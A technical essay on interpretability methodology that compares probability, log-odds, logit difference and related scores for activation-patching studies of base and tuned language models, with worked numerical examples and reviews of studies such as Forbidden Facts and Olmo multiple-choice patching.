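For one target on one prompt, saturation doesn't change the order of the components. Probability and log-probability both rise whenever log-odds rises, so all three scores put the patches in the same order, from most harmful to most helpful.

Sorting by absolute size, which circuit-finding methods often do, can break this agreement. From log-odds 6, a component that adds 2 nats raises the probability by 0.002, while one that removes 1 nat lowers it by 0.004. Attribution estimates avoid even this problem on a single prompt. The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds for every component in the model, so all the estimates shrink by the same factor. (Logit difference and KL divergence can produce a different order on a single prompt, because they respond differently to the other tokens.)

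Averaging over prompts causes the damage. Suppose the target starts at log-odds 6 on one prompt and log-odds 0 on another. Component A removes 2 nats on the first prompt only, and component B removes 1 nat on the second only.

| Score | Average effect of A | Average effect of B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Probability | 0.0078 | 0.1155 | 15 |
| Log-probability | 0.0078 | 0.3101 | 40 |
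| KL divergence | 0.0054 | 0.0601 | 11 |

A is twice as important as B by log-odds, and B is about 15 times as important as A by probability. Both rankings are useful. If someone samples from the model, B makes the target 23 percentage points less likely on its prompt and A makes it less than 2 points less likely, so B matters more to what users see. Log-odds is the better guide to how strongly each component pushes on the output.

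Confusing these questions is especially risky when comparing a base model with a tuned one. If tuning raises the log-odds on A's prompt from 0 to 6 but leaves A unchanged, A's effect on the probability falls from 0.381 to 0.016, and tuning would seem to have almost disabled A.

In attribution patching, averaging by probability in effect weights each prompt by p(1 − p). If 90 of 100 prompts have log-odds of 6 and the other 10 have log-odds of 0, the 10 uncertain prompts receive 92% of the total weight. The resulting circuit would mostly describe how the model handles those 10 prompts, even though its output is nearly certain on the other 90.

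There is an argument on the other side. The difference of probabilities in *Beyond Patching* always lies between −1 and 1, which makes prompts easier to compare. Its behaviour is easier to see in another form. If m = p_t + p_f is the combined probability of target and foil, and D is their logit difference, then

p_t − p_f = m · tanh(D/2).

The factor m is useful because a large logit difference between two tokens that the model would almost never output has little bearing on its behaviour. But tanh flattens quickly, so with m = 1, raising the logit difference D from 6 to 12 changes the score by only 0.005. The limited range makes prompts look comparable partly by hiding differences between the confident ones. Reporting m and D separately would preserve those differences while still showing how much m matters.

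Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, found saturation in three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Shi asked them whether actions were acceptable and steered them by adding vectors to the residual stream, a method related to patching. The probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1 on 59% of the benchmark examples, which Shi gave as a reason to measure changes in logits. A cutoff of 0.1 is too high to fully support this, because adding 2 nats at p = 0.1 would raise the probability to 0.45. Adding 2 nats at p = 0.001 would raise it only to 0.007, so the case for logits depends on how many examples have probabilities that low. Without base models for comparison, it is also unclear how much of the sharpness came from tuning. The experiment does show that a continuous score can change substantially while a discrete one changes little. Steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shifted the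 average logit score by 0.6 to 2.9 nats in four groups of prompts, but overall accuracy rose only from 0.613 to 0.650.

Fixed thresholds cause a similar distortion. Suppose a researcher counts a component as important if patching it lowers the probability by at least 0.02. Patching must then lower the log-odds by only 0.08 nats if they start at 0, but by 2.2 nats, about 28 times as much, if they start at 6. A threshold set in standard deviations, as Zhang and Nanda used, adjusts to the overall size of the effects but can't correct the unequal weighting of prompts.

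Rounding can then erase any remaining difference. Log-odds of 6 and 8 both print as a probability of 1.00 at two decimal places. The bfloat16 number format, which many people use to run large models, has no value between 0.9961 and 1, so every probability with log-odds above about 6.2 is rounded to exactly 1. Calculating log-odds from that rounded probability would give infinity. Calculating them from the logits in a more precise format is safer, but if the model outputs its logits in bfloat16, those between 16 and 32 are already rounded to steps of 0.125.

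The problem also occurs at higher precision and in models that haven't been tuned. Wu and colleagues got infinite KL divergences from Pythia-160M in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic because the softmax had rounded some tokens' probabilities to zero. Working with log-probabilities throughout avoids taking the logarithm of a rounded zero.

### If tuning rescales the logits

Suppose tuning multiplies every logit by k, as lowering the sampling temperature would. Every logit difference is then k times as large, and so is the measured effect of every patch. With k = 2.5, the tuned model's components would seem 2.5 times as important as the base model's.

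The recovered fraction removes this factor. More generally, if tuning turns a score S into aS + b, with the same a and b in the clean, corrupted and patched runs, then

[(aS_patched + b) − (aS_corrupted + b)] / [(aS_clean + b) − (aS_corrupted + b)] = (S_patched − S_corrupted) / (S_clean − S_corrupted).

The constant b cancels in each bracket, and a cancels in the division. Rescaling is the case a = k, b = 0, so it leaves the recovered fraction of the logit difference unchanged. This isn't true of scores that apply a softmax to the logits.

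The Rome and Paris example from the first section shows how much the other scores change. In the clean, corrupted and patched runs, the logits were 6, 1 and 4 for "Rome" and 1, 6 and 3 for "Paris". The rescaling also applies to the remaining tokens, and we assume there are 10,000 of them with equal logits. The last column shows a different kind of tuning, which adds 3 to the "Rome" logit in all three runs.

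| Score | Recovered fraction before tuning | All logits × 2.5 | 3 added to "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Log-probability | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Logit difference | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Log-odds | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Candidate-set probability | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

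Measured by probability, the same patch appears to restore a third of the behaviour in the base model and almost all of it in the rescaled one. The fraction measured by log-odds also changes a little, because rescaling makes the total probability of the 10,000 unlikely tokens negligible and leaves "Paris" as the only alternative that matters. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, log-odds and logit difference would be identical, and rescaling would change neither fraction.

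Rescaling can also lower the recovered probability. If the patched logits were 3 for "Rome" and 4 for "Paris", the patch would recover 0.40 of the logit difference in both models, but the recovered probability would fall from 0.12 to 0.08. As k grows, the softmax concentrates probability on the most likely token, so the probability score approaches top-1 accuracy and takes on the weaknesses that Heimersheim and Nanda describe in discrete scores. Components that each contribute part of an answer can all look unimportant, or the one that happens to push the target into first place can look like the only one that matters.

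Sharpening leaves the recovered fraction of the logit difference unchanged if k is the same in all three runs. But k may differ between runs if the model's temperature depends on the final normalisation, because a patch or a change of prompt can alter the length of the final vector. With k = 3 in the clean and corrupted runs but 2 in the patched run, the logit differences of 5, −5 and 1 become 15, −15 and 2, and the recovered fraction falls from 0.60 to 0.57.

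### If tuning adds a reward

Classic RLHF balances reward against drift from the starting model, also called the reference model. For a prompt x and response y, with r for the reward, π for the tuned model's distribution and π_ref for the reference model's, the objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the known solution to this problem:

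π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. π* maximizes the objective because the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π*.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z(x). Taking logarithms then gives

log [π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x)] = log [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β.

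Ideal RLHF therefore adds the difference in reward between two responses, divided by β, to their log-odds. Unlike rescaling, this can reverse a preference. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.6 adds 6 nats, which turns an even choice into 99.75% against 0.25%. Halving β would double the amount added.

Patching usually scores one token, while the reward applies to a whole reply. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out the token-level version. When the reward comes only at the end, the amount that training adds between two possible next tokens is the difference in their soft values, divided by β. The soft value of a token is

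V = β log E[exp(r/β)],

where the average is over the ways the reference model might continue after that token. As *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) notes, this kind of average lies between the ordinary mean of the reward and its maximum. It is close to the mean when β is large and approaches the maximum as β shrinks.

The formula suggests that sharpening should vary a lot within a reply. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.1. If one token early in the reply leads to a right answer half the time and another a quarter of the time, the difference in soft value adds only 0.69 nats in favour of the better token. At the answer itself, where one token guarantees success and the other failure, it adds 10 nats. This kind of training should therefore cause the most saturation at the answer token, which patching studies most often score.

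Real models only approximate these results. Training stops before reaching the optimum, some reinforcement learning recipes drop the KL penalty, and the formula doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning. The formula is best read as describing the direction in which training changes a model.

In patching, the effect on the recovered fraction depends on which runs contain the addition. If reward favours "Rome" by the same amount in all three runs, the addition is the constant b in the invariance formula, and the recovered fraction of the logit difference stays at 0.60. A general preference for one option letter might add a constant in this way.

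A reward for correct answers favours "Rome" on the Colosseum prompt and "Paris" on the Louvre prompt. Suppose it raises the logit difference from 5 to 8 in the clean run and lowers it from −5 to −8 in the corrupted run. The reward formula gives no value for the patched run, because the model wasn't trained on patched runs. The patching result depends on how much of the learned preference the patched activation carries.

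If the patched activation carries none of the preference, the patched run keeps the corrupted run's shift of −3, so its logit difference falls from 1 to −2 and the recovered fraction drops from 0.60 to 0.38. If the activation carries the whole preference, the logit difference rises to 4 and the fraction to 0.75. The fraction stays at 0.60 only if the activation carries exactly 60% of the preference.

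A change in the recovered fraction after tuning could therefore show where the new preference passes through the network. A larger logit difference is by itself much weaker evidence, since rescaling alone could explain it.

### Choosing the foil

Logit difference avoids saturation because it compares only two tokens, so the choice of foil matters. The corrupted prompt usually supplies the foil, such as "Paris", but after tuning the target's main rival may be another token, such as the first word of a refusal or "The" at the start of a full sentence. If a patch moved 3 nats from "The" to "Rome" and "Paris" rose by the same amount as "Rome", the Rome–Paris difference would not change, but log-odds would show the gain for "Rome". *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses log-odds for Llama-2-chat.

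Researchers often use more than one foil. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the mean logit of nine alternative confidence levels from the logit of the level the model originally chose. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the right answer's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four options, because some components help the right answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones. Shi instead takes the logarithm of the ratio of the combined probability of four words of approval, including "Yes" and "Acceptable", to that of four words of disapproval.

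In a sharp model, comparing the target with the mean logit of the alternatives can give a very different result from comparing it with their summed probability. Suppose the target's logit is 10, the closest alternative's is 9, and eight others are at −5. If a patch lowers those eight to −7, the target's advantage over the mean grows by 1.8 nats, but its log-odds against all the alternatives change by less than 0.00001. The mean gives every alternative equal weight, even those that already had almost no probability. Summing the probabilities avoids this because the closest alternative contributes almost all of the sum.

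Tuning can also change the false recovery from a patch that merely damages the model. If the damage brings the Rome–Paris difference to 0, rescaling leaves the false recovery at 0.50, but a constant preference against "Rome" can raise it. For example, if tuning subtracts 3 from the logit difference in both unpatched runs, the differences become 2 and −8, and a patch that still brings the difference to 0 appears to recover 0.80.

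Log-odds clearly show the damage if it flattens the whole output. With 10,002 equally likely tokens, the log-odds of "Rome" are −9.2, below the −5.3 of the original corrupted run. The recovered fraction is −0.62, so the patch correctly looks harmful.

### Small denominators

The recovered fraction divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, so it becomes unstable when that gap is small. Sharpening can widen or narrow the gap. If a tuned model gives different answers to the two prompts, each with high probability, the target's probability falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and the gap is large. The gap is close to 0 when the model gives the same answer to both prompts with high probability.

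If the clean run has log-odds of 6, the corrupted run 4 and the patched run 2, the recovered fraction in log-odds is −1, because the patch moved the output further from the clean run by as much as the corruption had. In probability, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is only 0.016, and the recovered fraction is −6.5. A few values like this can decide the result when they are averaged with values from ordinary prompts.

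Wu and colleagues found the same instability when measuring whole circuits in GPT-2 small. They measured unfaithfulness as the distance of the recovered fraction from 1, so 0 is ideal. On one set of subject–verb agreement prompts, most circuits scored well, but one reached about 20, even though they had fitted a separate circuit to each prompt. The worst values came from prompts with a very small gap between the full model's clean and corrupted scores. Without dividing by this gap, the error tended to be larger on prompts where the gap was large, so the extreme values came mostly from the small denominator.

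They also found that when the gap was small, the effect was spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size left out a larger share of it. A small denominator can therefore coincide with a real but modest difference in how well the circuit covers the behaviour.

One solution is to drop the unstable prompts. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) patched Qwen2.5-7B and filtered out pairs with small denominators, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task. Filtering separately for a base model and a tuned model would leave the comparison with two different sets of prompts. Keeping only the pairs that pass in both models avoids this, but also removes the prompts on which tuning made the model insensitive to the corruption.

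Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects and the gaps across prompts before dividing. Suppose the clean–corrupted gaps on two prompts are 10 and 0.1, and a patch moves the scores by 6 and 0.3. The recovered fractions are 0.6 and 3.0, with a mean of 1.8. Dividing the total effect of 6.3 by the total gap of 10.1 gives 0.62, which is much closer to the fraction for the first prompt, where the patch had a substantial effect.

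Adding first gives more weight to prompts with larger gaps, and tuning can change which prompts those are. If tuning doubles every logit difference on the first prompt and leaves the second alone, the combined fraction moves from 0.62 to 0.61. The change is small because the first prompt already had most of the weight. If both gaps instead started at 10, with recovered fractions of 0.9 and 0.3, the same doubling would raise the combined fraction from 0.60 to 0.70, although neither prompt's fraction had changed.

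## Log-odds in Llama-2-chat: the forbidden-fact study

In *Forbidden Facts*, an early patching study of a chat model, Wang and colleagues investigated how Llama-2-chat avoids a word it has been told not to say. They chose log-odds as their score because of saturation.

### The task and the filter

Each prompt instructs the model to complete a fact truthfully with one word and forbids one word. For example, the system message forbids "California", and the user's message is "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". Wang and colleagues call this a competing prompt, because the model can't both obey and answer correctly. A non-competing prompt uses the same fact but forbids a wrong answer. Both prompts forbid a word in the same way, so comparing them isolates the effect of forbidding the right answer.

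The study uses a dataset of 2,634 prompts and a filter with two conditions. The model must give the right answer a probability above 50% when the prompt allows it, and forbidding that answer must cut its odds, p/(1 − p), at least a hundredfold. A hundredfold cut is 4.6 nats of log-odds, or 2 units in the base-10 logarithms the study uses. On average, the odds fell more than a thousandfold, or 6.9 nats.

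The model can still give the forbidden answer on a prompt that passes the filter. A hundredfold cut in the odds lowers a probability of 50% to about 1%, but lowers a probability of 99.9% only to about 91%.

### First-order patching

In Llama-2-7b-chat, the final residual vector at the last token is the sum of 1,057 smaller vectors. One comes from the token embedding, 1,024 from attention heads and 32 from MLP layers. Write r_i(c) for the vector from component i on the competing prompt and r_i(n) for its vector on the non-competing prompt. The component's score is the average over prompts of

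LO(r_i(c) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(n)) − LO(Σ_j r_j(n)),

where LO is the log-odds of the right answer after the final normalisation and softmax. In other words, Wang and colleagues start with the run that allows the right answer, swap in one component's vector from the run that forbids it, and record how far the log-odds fall.

They call this first-order patching. Unlike in ordinary activation patching, later layers don't recompute after the swap, so if an early head changes what a later MLP layer writes, that effect is attributed to the MLP layer. The ranking therefore identifies the components that write the suppression into the final vector, but it can miss the ones that determine which word to suppress. That earlier computation seems to matter, because the strongest suppressing heads attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer.

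### About 35 components

Swapping the top 35 components in the 7B model, 28 heads and 7 MLP layers, reproduced the full suppression. The 13B model needed 36 and the 70B model 34. The 70B model has about five times as many components as the 7B model. (The project's write-up gives 10,570, but 80 layers of 64 heads, 80 MLP layers and one embedding make 5,201.)

The exact count is less certain than its stability across model sizes suggests. A workshop version by Wang and colleagues gave 41 for the 7B model, and the write-up gave 37 and 38 for the larger two. In the 7B count, the top 15 components produced about 80% of the effect, leaving less than 1% each, on average, for the other 26. Because so many components contribute so little, a small change in the prompts or code could easily change the count by several. The researchers also found late in the project that their software library had converted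 Llama 2 incorrectly. The converted models still wrote coherent text, but their logits differed significantly from the originals. Corrected code gave essentially the same results.

Some of the other 1,022 components raise the log-odds of the forbidden answer, so the count can leave out components that lower them. Suppose four components score −3, −2, −1 and +1. The total is −5, and the top two already reach it, even though the third also suppresses the answer.

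### The case for log-odds

The main example in the study is a rise in probability from 99% to 99.9999%. The table compares it with three other changes.

| Change in probability | Change in log-odds | Change in probability score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% → 99.9999% | +9.22 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| 1% → 0.0001% | −9.22 | −0.010 | −9.21 |
| 9.1% → 90.9% | +4.61 | +0.818 | +2.30 |
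| 0.001% → 0.1% | +4.61 | +0.001 | +4.61 |

Wang and colleagues argue from cases like the top two rows that a difference of 9.2 nats in the output must reflect a large difference in the activations. Yet such a difference barely changes the probability when it is near 0 or 1, and barely changes the log-probability when the probability is near 1. Probabilities near 1 matter most here because the patches start from runs in which the right answer is allowed and usually likely. Heimersheim and Nanda nevertheless described log-probability as broadly a good score in their guide the following year.

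The bottom two rows show a drawback of log-odds. A patch that raises the forbidden word's probability from 0.001% to 0.1% gets the same score as one that raises it from 9% to 91%, even though the model would still almost never say the word after the first patch. A component that seems to work against the instruction might therefore only be raising the word from extremely unlikely to very unlikely.

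Zhang and Nanda had recommended logit difference the same year, but this task has no obvious foil to compare against, because the prompt forbids a word without specifying a replacement. Log-odds can be computed without choosing a foil.

Wang and colleagues also prove that raising one logit by c, with all the others fixed, raises that token's log-odds by exactly c. Real components usually move many logits at once. If δ_t is the change in the target's logit, δ_j the change in another token's logit, and q_j that token's share of all the probability outside the target, the change in log-odds is

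δ_t − log Σ_{j≠t} q_j exp(δ_j).

A component can therefore lower the target's log-odds just by promoting its rivals.

### Components as independent evidence

Log-odds can also be interpreted through Bayes' rule, which updates the odds of a hypothesis on a piece of evidence by multiplying them by the Bayes factor. This factor is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so independent pieces of evidence each add a fixed amount to the log-odds.

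Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, and three components each supply evidence with a Bayes factor of 1/10. The probability falls to 47%, then 8%, then 0.9%. The log-odds fall by 2.3 nats each time, while the probability falls by 43, 39 and 7 percentage points. Measured by probability, the last component looks much weaker only because it comes last.

Wang and colleagues treat each component's score as an average log Bayes factor in this sense. One could give that name to any change in log-odds, so using it adds no testable prediction. The testable claim is that the components are independent, which implies that patching several together should have the same effect as the sum of their separate effects.

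The forbidden-fact study's additivity plot shows that the components' joint effect is larger than the sum of their individual effects. The study concludes that the components act "somewhat independently" and that the Bayesian reading is only partly valid. That seems fair, although the excess doesn't necessarily mean that the components interact. First-order patching prevents later layers from responding, so the excess must come from the final normalisation or the way log-odds combines the logits.

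The formula for log-odds could make the components' combined effect larger than the sum of their separate effects, even if they don't interact. Suppose each of two components lowers the target's logit by 1 and raises by 2 the logit of a replacement word that starts with 10% of the probability not assigned to the target. Each component alone lowers the target's log-odds by 1.49, for a sum of 2.99, but together they lower it by 3.85. The combined drop is larger because the replacement word holds most of the non-target probability once both components have promoted it. If the final normalisation stays fixed, the logit difference between the target and the replacement falls by 3 for each component and 6 for both. Redrawing the additivity plot with logit differences and a fixed normalisation would test this explanation.

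The project's write-up calculates how many components are needed by adding their separate scores, on the grounds that they are independent. If the components' joint effect exceeds this sum, the method could overstate the number needed.

Log-odds came closer to additive in a different kind of experiment. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, pushed three instruction-tuned models towards personas such as narcissism, using examples in the prompt and a steering vector added to the activations. They modelled the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona as

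a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the models' probabilities at r = 0.98.

This supports adding the effects of two interventions, but it doesn't show that dozens of components are independent. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many prompts, and the pattern broke down under very strong steering. Because probabilities saturate, a correlation between them can hide errors where log-odds is large.

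### What the filter leaves out

Because of the filter, the 35 components describe how Llama-2-chat suppresses an answer when suppression is strong. They may not describe what happens when the instruction has little effect or backfires.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), a similar study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, included such failures. Rana ran 2,500 prompts, each calling for one particular word, with and without an instruction not to use that word. The model broke the instruction in only 5% of sampled answers when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, but in 44% when it was at least 0.8. Failures were therefore most common on prompts where the word was very likely without the instruction, the kind that pass the 50% condition in the forbidden-fact study.

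Rana then patched 250 prompts, copying the residual stream at the answer position from the run without the instruction into the run with it. Where the model had obeyed the instruction, the patch raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38. Where it had not, the patch lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the instruction had made the word more likely in those cases.

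The reversal occurs for some prompts but is probably not typical of failures. Rana sampled equally from five bands of initial probability. The top band contained 70% of all failures but only about a fifth of the failures patched, and in that band the instruction still lowered the word's probability on average. Most failures at high confidence seem to be cases of weak suppression.

Rana scored the patches by change in probability, which affects how large the gap between success and failure looks. In the top band, the instruction lowered the average probability of the word's first token from 0.94 to 0.86 in failures and from 0.93 to 0.22 in successes. The fall in probability is about nine times as large in successes, but the fall in log-odds, computed from those averages, is only about four times as large (3.85 against 0.94 nats). This comparison is rough because averaging the log-odds of individual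 prompts could give a different ratio.

Wang and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on instructions but couldn't get reliable results on the task. They didn't test a base model, so their study can't show whether RLHF created the suppression mechanism or how much of the saturation came from tuning.

Log-odds alone wouldn't have made that comparison fair. If tuning multiplied every logit by 2.5 and one other token held nearly all the probability outside the target, a thousandfold fall in the tuned model's odds would correspond to only a 16-fold fall in the base model's. The filter's hundredfold threshold would correspond to about sixfold, so many prompts could pass in the tuned model and fail in the base model even if both used the same mechanism.

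### Scores in later work on tuned models

Later researchers have not settled on log-odds. Shi scored moral judgements with a similar measure, the log ratio of the probability of approving words to that of disapproving words. This equals the log-odds of approval when the eight words together hold all the probability. When they don't, a patch could make the model much more likely to output some other word without changing Shi's score.

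Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used log-probability in *Don't Think of the White Bear* to study instructions of the form "do not mention X" in nine models. Saturation affects log-probability less if the forbidden word starts out unlikely. They switched off the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time and found that most had almost no effect, while a few changed the forbidden word's score by up to 4 logits in either direction. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total effect that made the word more likely.

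That resembles the short list of strong components in Llama-2-chat, but the counts aren't directly comparable because later layers respond when a head is switched off. Mann and colleagues included both base and tuned models, but didn't compare any base model with its tuned version.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also uses log-probability, measuring how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is to refuse a request by the log-probability that its reply begins with "I can't". This score saturates when that opening is nearly certain. Log-odds would avoid the saturation but would still not capture refusals that begin differently. About 88% of refusals begin with "I can't", and the score separates refusals from other replies only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.764, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

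## Logits against probabilities in multiple-choice patching of an instruct model

A multiple-choice question supplies alternative answers to compare, unlike a prompt that forbids a word. A researcher can therefore track the letters A, B, C and D directly, as logits or as probabilities. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) scored the same patches both ways in Olmo 0724 7B Instruct. They call the softmax probabilities "probits".

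### Swapping the right letter

The simplest of their three datasets, Colors, is a copying task. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours beside the letters A to D. Every model they tested could answer "yellow" when the prompt had no options, so a wrong letter suggests trouble with the multiple-choice format. The other two datasets are HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, and MMLU, which has exam-style questions in 57 subjects. They used 105 questions from Colors and 1,000 from each of the others. Three solved examples come before each question, and the prompt ends with "The correct answer is:", so the next token should be the letter.

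Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote four versions of each question, with the right answer in a different position each time. Suppose the right letter is A in one version and B in another. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the B version, after one layer, into the same place in the A version. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded the final scores of all four letters. They did this for each of Olmo's 32 layers, using only questions that the model got right in both versions.

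Both prompts are ordinary questions and neither is the corrupted one, so a single patch works as noising for A and denoising for B. The results looked similar whichever version they patched into. They also patched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, but describe Olmo in the most detail.

### Where the two scores agree and differ

On both Colors and HellaSwag, patching layer 24 (numbering from 0) changed Olmo's answer from A to B, but patching an earlier layer did not. Patching layers 22 and 23 also had a small effect on HellaSwag. Patching attention and MLP outputs separately showed that attention was mainly responsible for the effect at layer 24, which Wiegreffe and colleagues traced to a single head.

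This makes sense if that head copies information about the answer from earlier in the prompt to the last token. After a patch at layer 23, the head still copies the answer from the options of the A version, whereas a patch at layer 24 brings in what the head has already copied in the B version.

Layer 29 was decisive when the two versions used different symbols. The researchers found this when they patched from prompts with the options Q, Z, R and X into prompts with A to D, and when they patched from letters into the digits 1 to 4 while keeping the right answer in the same position. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the answer and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

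Logits and probabilities identify the same decisive layers, but the experiment's design makes this agreement likely. Patching the output of the last layer replaces everything that the next-token prediction depends on, so the patched run must match the B version exactly under any score. Patching the earliest layers leaves the output close to the A version, because the last token has received little information about the options by then. Both curves therefore start and end in the same places, and the choice of score affects only their shape in between.

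Logits and probabilities differ more for the losing letters. Wiegreffe and colleagues noticed that the layers after 24 slightly lowered the logits of the other options, which is hard to see in probabilities when the winning letter already has nearly all the probability. They plotted the patches of attention, MLPs and single heads only in logits, so they didn't check the single-head result against probabilities as they did the layer result.

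### The case for logits

Wiegreffe and colleagues give two reasons to use logits. One, which they take from Zhang and Nanda, is that logits reveal components that push an answer down. A component might give answer C an unusually low logit, but the softmax turns both low and average logits into probabilities near 0.

Sharpening makes this argument stronger, because saturation also hides pushes against a leading letter that is nearly certain.

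Their other reason is that each component adds a vector to the residual stream, so the components' direct contributions to the logits add up. They note that this assumes no normalisation before the logits. Their own formula for the logits includes a layer normalisation, so the contributions add exactly only if its scale stays fixed. Additivity also matters less for the layer patches than for heads and MLPs. It matters little there because each layer patch replaces the whole residual stream at the last token, including what earlier layers added.

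*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which uses patching to study how models count letters in words, gives another reason to use logits. It rejects a probability-based score as too sensitive to small logit changes when the right token is already unlikely. But a plain probability is least sensitive in that case, so any instability probably comes from dividing by a small gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Logits are still the better choice here, but for a different reason than the one the paper gives.

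Raw logits have a serious weakness of their own, since a patch can raise all of them together without changing the output.

### The case for probabilities

Wiegreffe and colleagues also used probabilities because a shift shared by all the logits leaves them unchanged. Such a shift leaves the logit difference unchanged too. If only the logits of the four answer letters rise together, the letters' probabilities change but the logit difference does not, as Zhang and Nanda pointed out for names.

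Wiegreffe and colleagues used vocabulary projection, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate vector to see which tokens would get the highest logits. They found that the MLP at layer 29 raised the logits of all four letters but barely changed the gap between them. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the gap.

Suppose A has a logit of 5, the other three letters have 2 each, and the rest of the vocabulary has the same total probability as a single token with a logit of 6. A's probability is 0.26. Adding 3 to all four letters' logits raises it to 0.78, although A's logit is still 3 above each of the others. Full-vocabulary probability therefore depends both on which letter the model favours and on how likely it is to answer with a letter at all. Renormalising over the four letters would isolate the first.

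This could affect comparisons between prompts as well as between models. With three solved examples in the prompt, Olmo's last layers raised the logits of all four letters, and the predicted letter received nearly all the probability. Without the examples, the predicted letter received a smaller share, though overall accuracy was similar.

The full set of logits ranks the answer within the whole vocabulary just as probabilities do, because the softmax doesn't change the order of the tokens. This rank determines what the model outputs if it always picks the most likely token, but it isn't a reason to prefer probabilities. A letter with probability 0.6 must rank first, but a single probability of 0.3 leaves the rank unclear. In their projection plots, Wiegreffe and colleagues solve this by also showing the highest score of any token outside the answer letters, which works equally well with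 logits.

### Comparing models on a scale from 0 to 1

Their remaining reason is that probabilities allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales. Raw logits don't allow this, as they say, but equal internal effects can still change the probabilities by different amounts if one model is more certain than another.

In an invented example, two models answer a question with the same mechanism, but the sharper model's logits are all 2.5 times as large. Almost all the probability is on answers A and B. The patch copies the residual stream from the B version of the question into the A version after one of three consecutive layers.

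| Layer patched | A minus B, flatter model | A minus B, sharper model | Share of the swap completed, both models | Fall in probability of A, flatter model | Fall in probability of A, sharper model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 3 | 7.5 | 0.125 | 0.029 | 0.0005 |
| Second | 1 | 2.5 | 0.375 | 0.251 | 0.076 |
| Third | −4 | −10 | 1 | 0.964 | 0.9999 |

When effects are measured by probability, much of the decision seems to happen at the second layer in the flatter model, and nearly all of it at the third in the sharper one. If these were a base model and its tuned version, a researcher might conclude that tuning had concentrated the decision in one layer. But patching recovers the same fraction of the logit difference towards B in both models. In probability terms, small effects like those at layers 22 and 23 in Olmo are the most likely to disappear in a sharper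 model. Probability is still the better measure of how much a patch changes the answers users would see.

Olmo's checkpoints from before any assistant tuning show that similarly accurate models can differ in how certain they are. On Colors, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the base model was 97% accurate after 100,000 training steps, but the gaps between its letter logits were still small and widened substantially only with much longer training. By the end, after about 652,000 steps, the model was 100% accurate and gave high probability only to the right letter. A probability score would probably show much larger patching effects in the final base model than in the earlier checkpoint, even if both used the same mechanism.

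### Base and instruct versions

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the accuracy of Olmo's base, SFT and instruct versions, but of these they patched only the instruct version. With three examples and the letters A to D, the base and instruct versions scored as follows.

| Dataset | Olmo base | Olmo Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Colors | 100% | 100% |
| MMLU | 53% | 53.5% |
| HellaSwag | 39% | 62.4% |

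Colors and MMLU would have been good tasks for comparing patches, because the two models' accuracy hardly differs on them. HellaSwag, where accuracy differs more, would be harder. The method uses only questions that a model gets right in both versions, so the two models would keep different sets of questions unless the researchers restricted the comparison to those both models answered correctly.

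They did apply vocabulary projection to the base model. On MMLU and HellaSwag, the gaps between its letter logits were small even when it answered correctly, and the correct letter's scores in the last two layers were lower and more variable than on Colors. This compares datasets within one model, so it doesn't show what tuning changed. They didn't test whether layer 24 is also decisive in the base model.

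### What later multiple-choice studies use

Later studies of tuned models have mostly moved away from full-vocabulary probability, but they haven't agreed on a replacement. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the residual streams of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to predict the winning option. They then patched only the part of the residual stream that the probes used, and reported the fraction of the correct letter's raw logit that this recovered.

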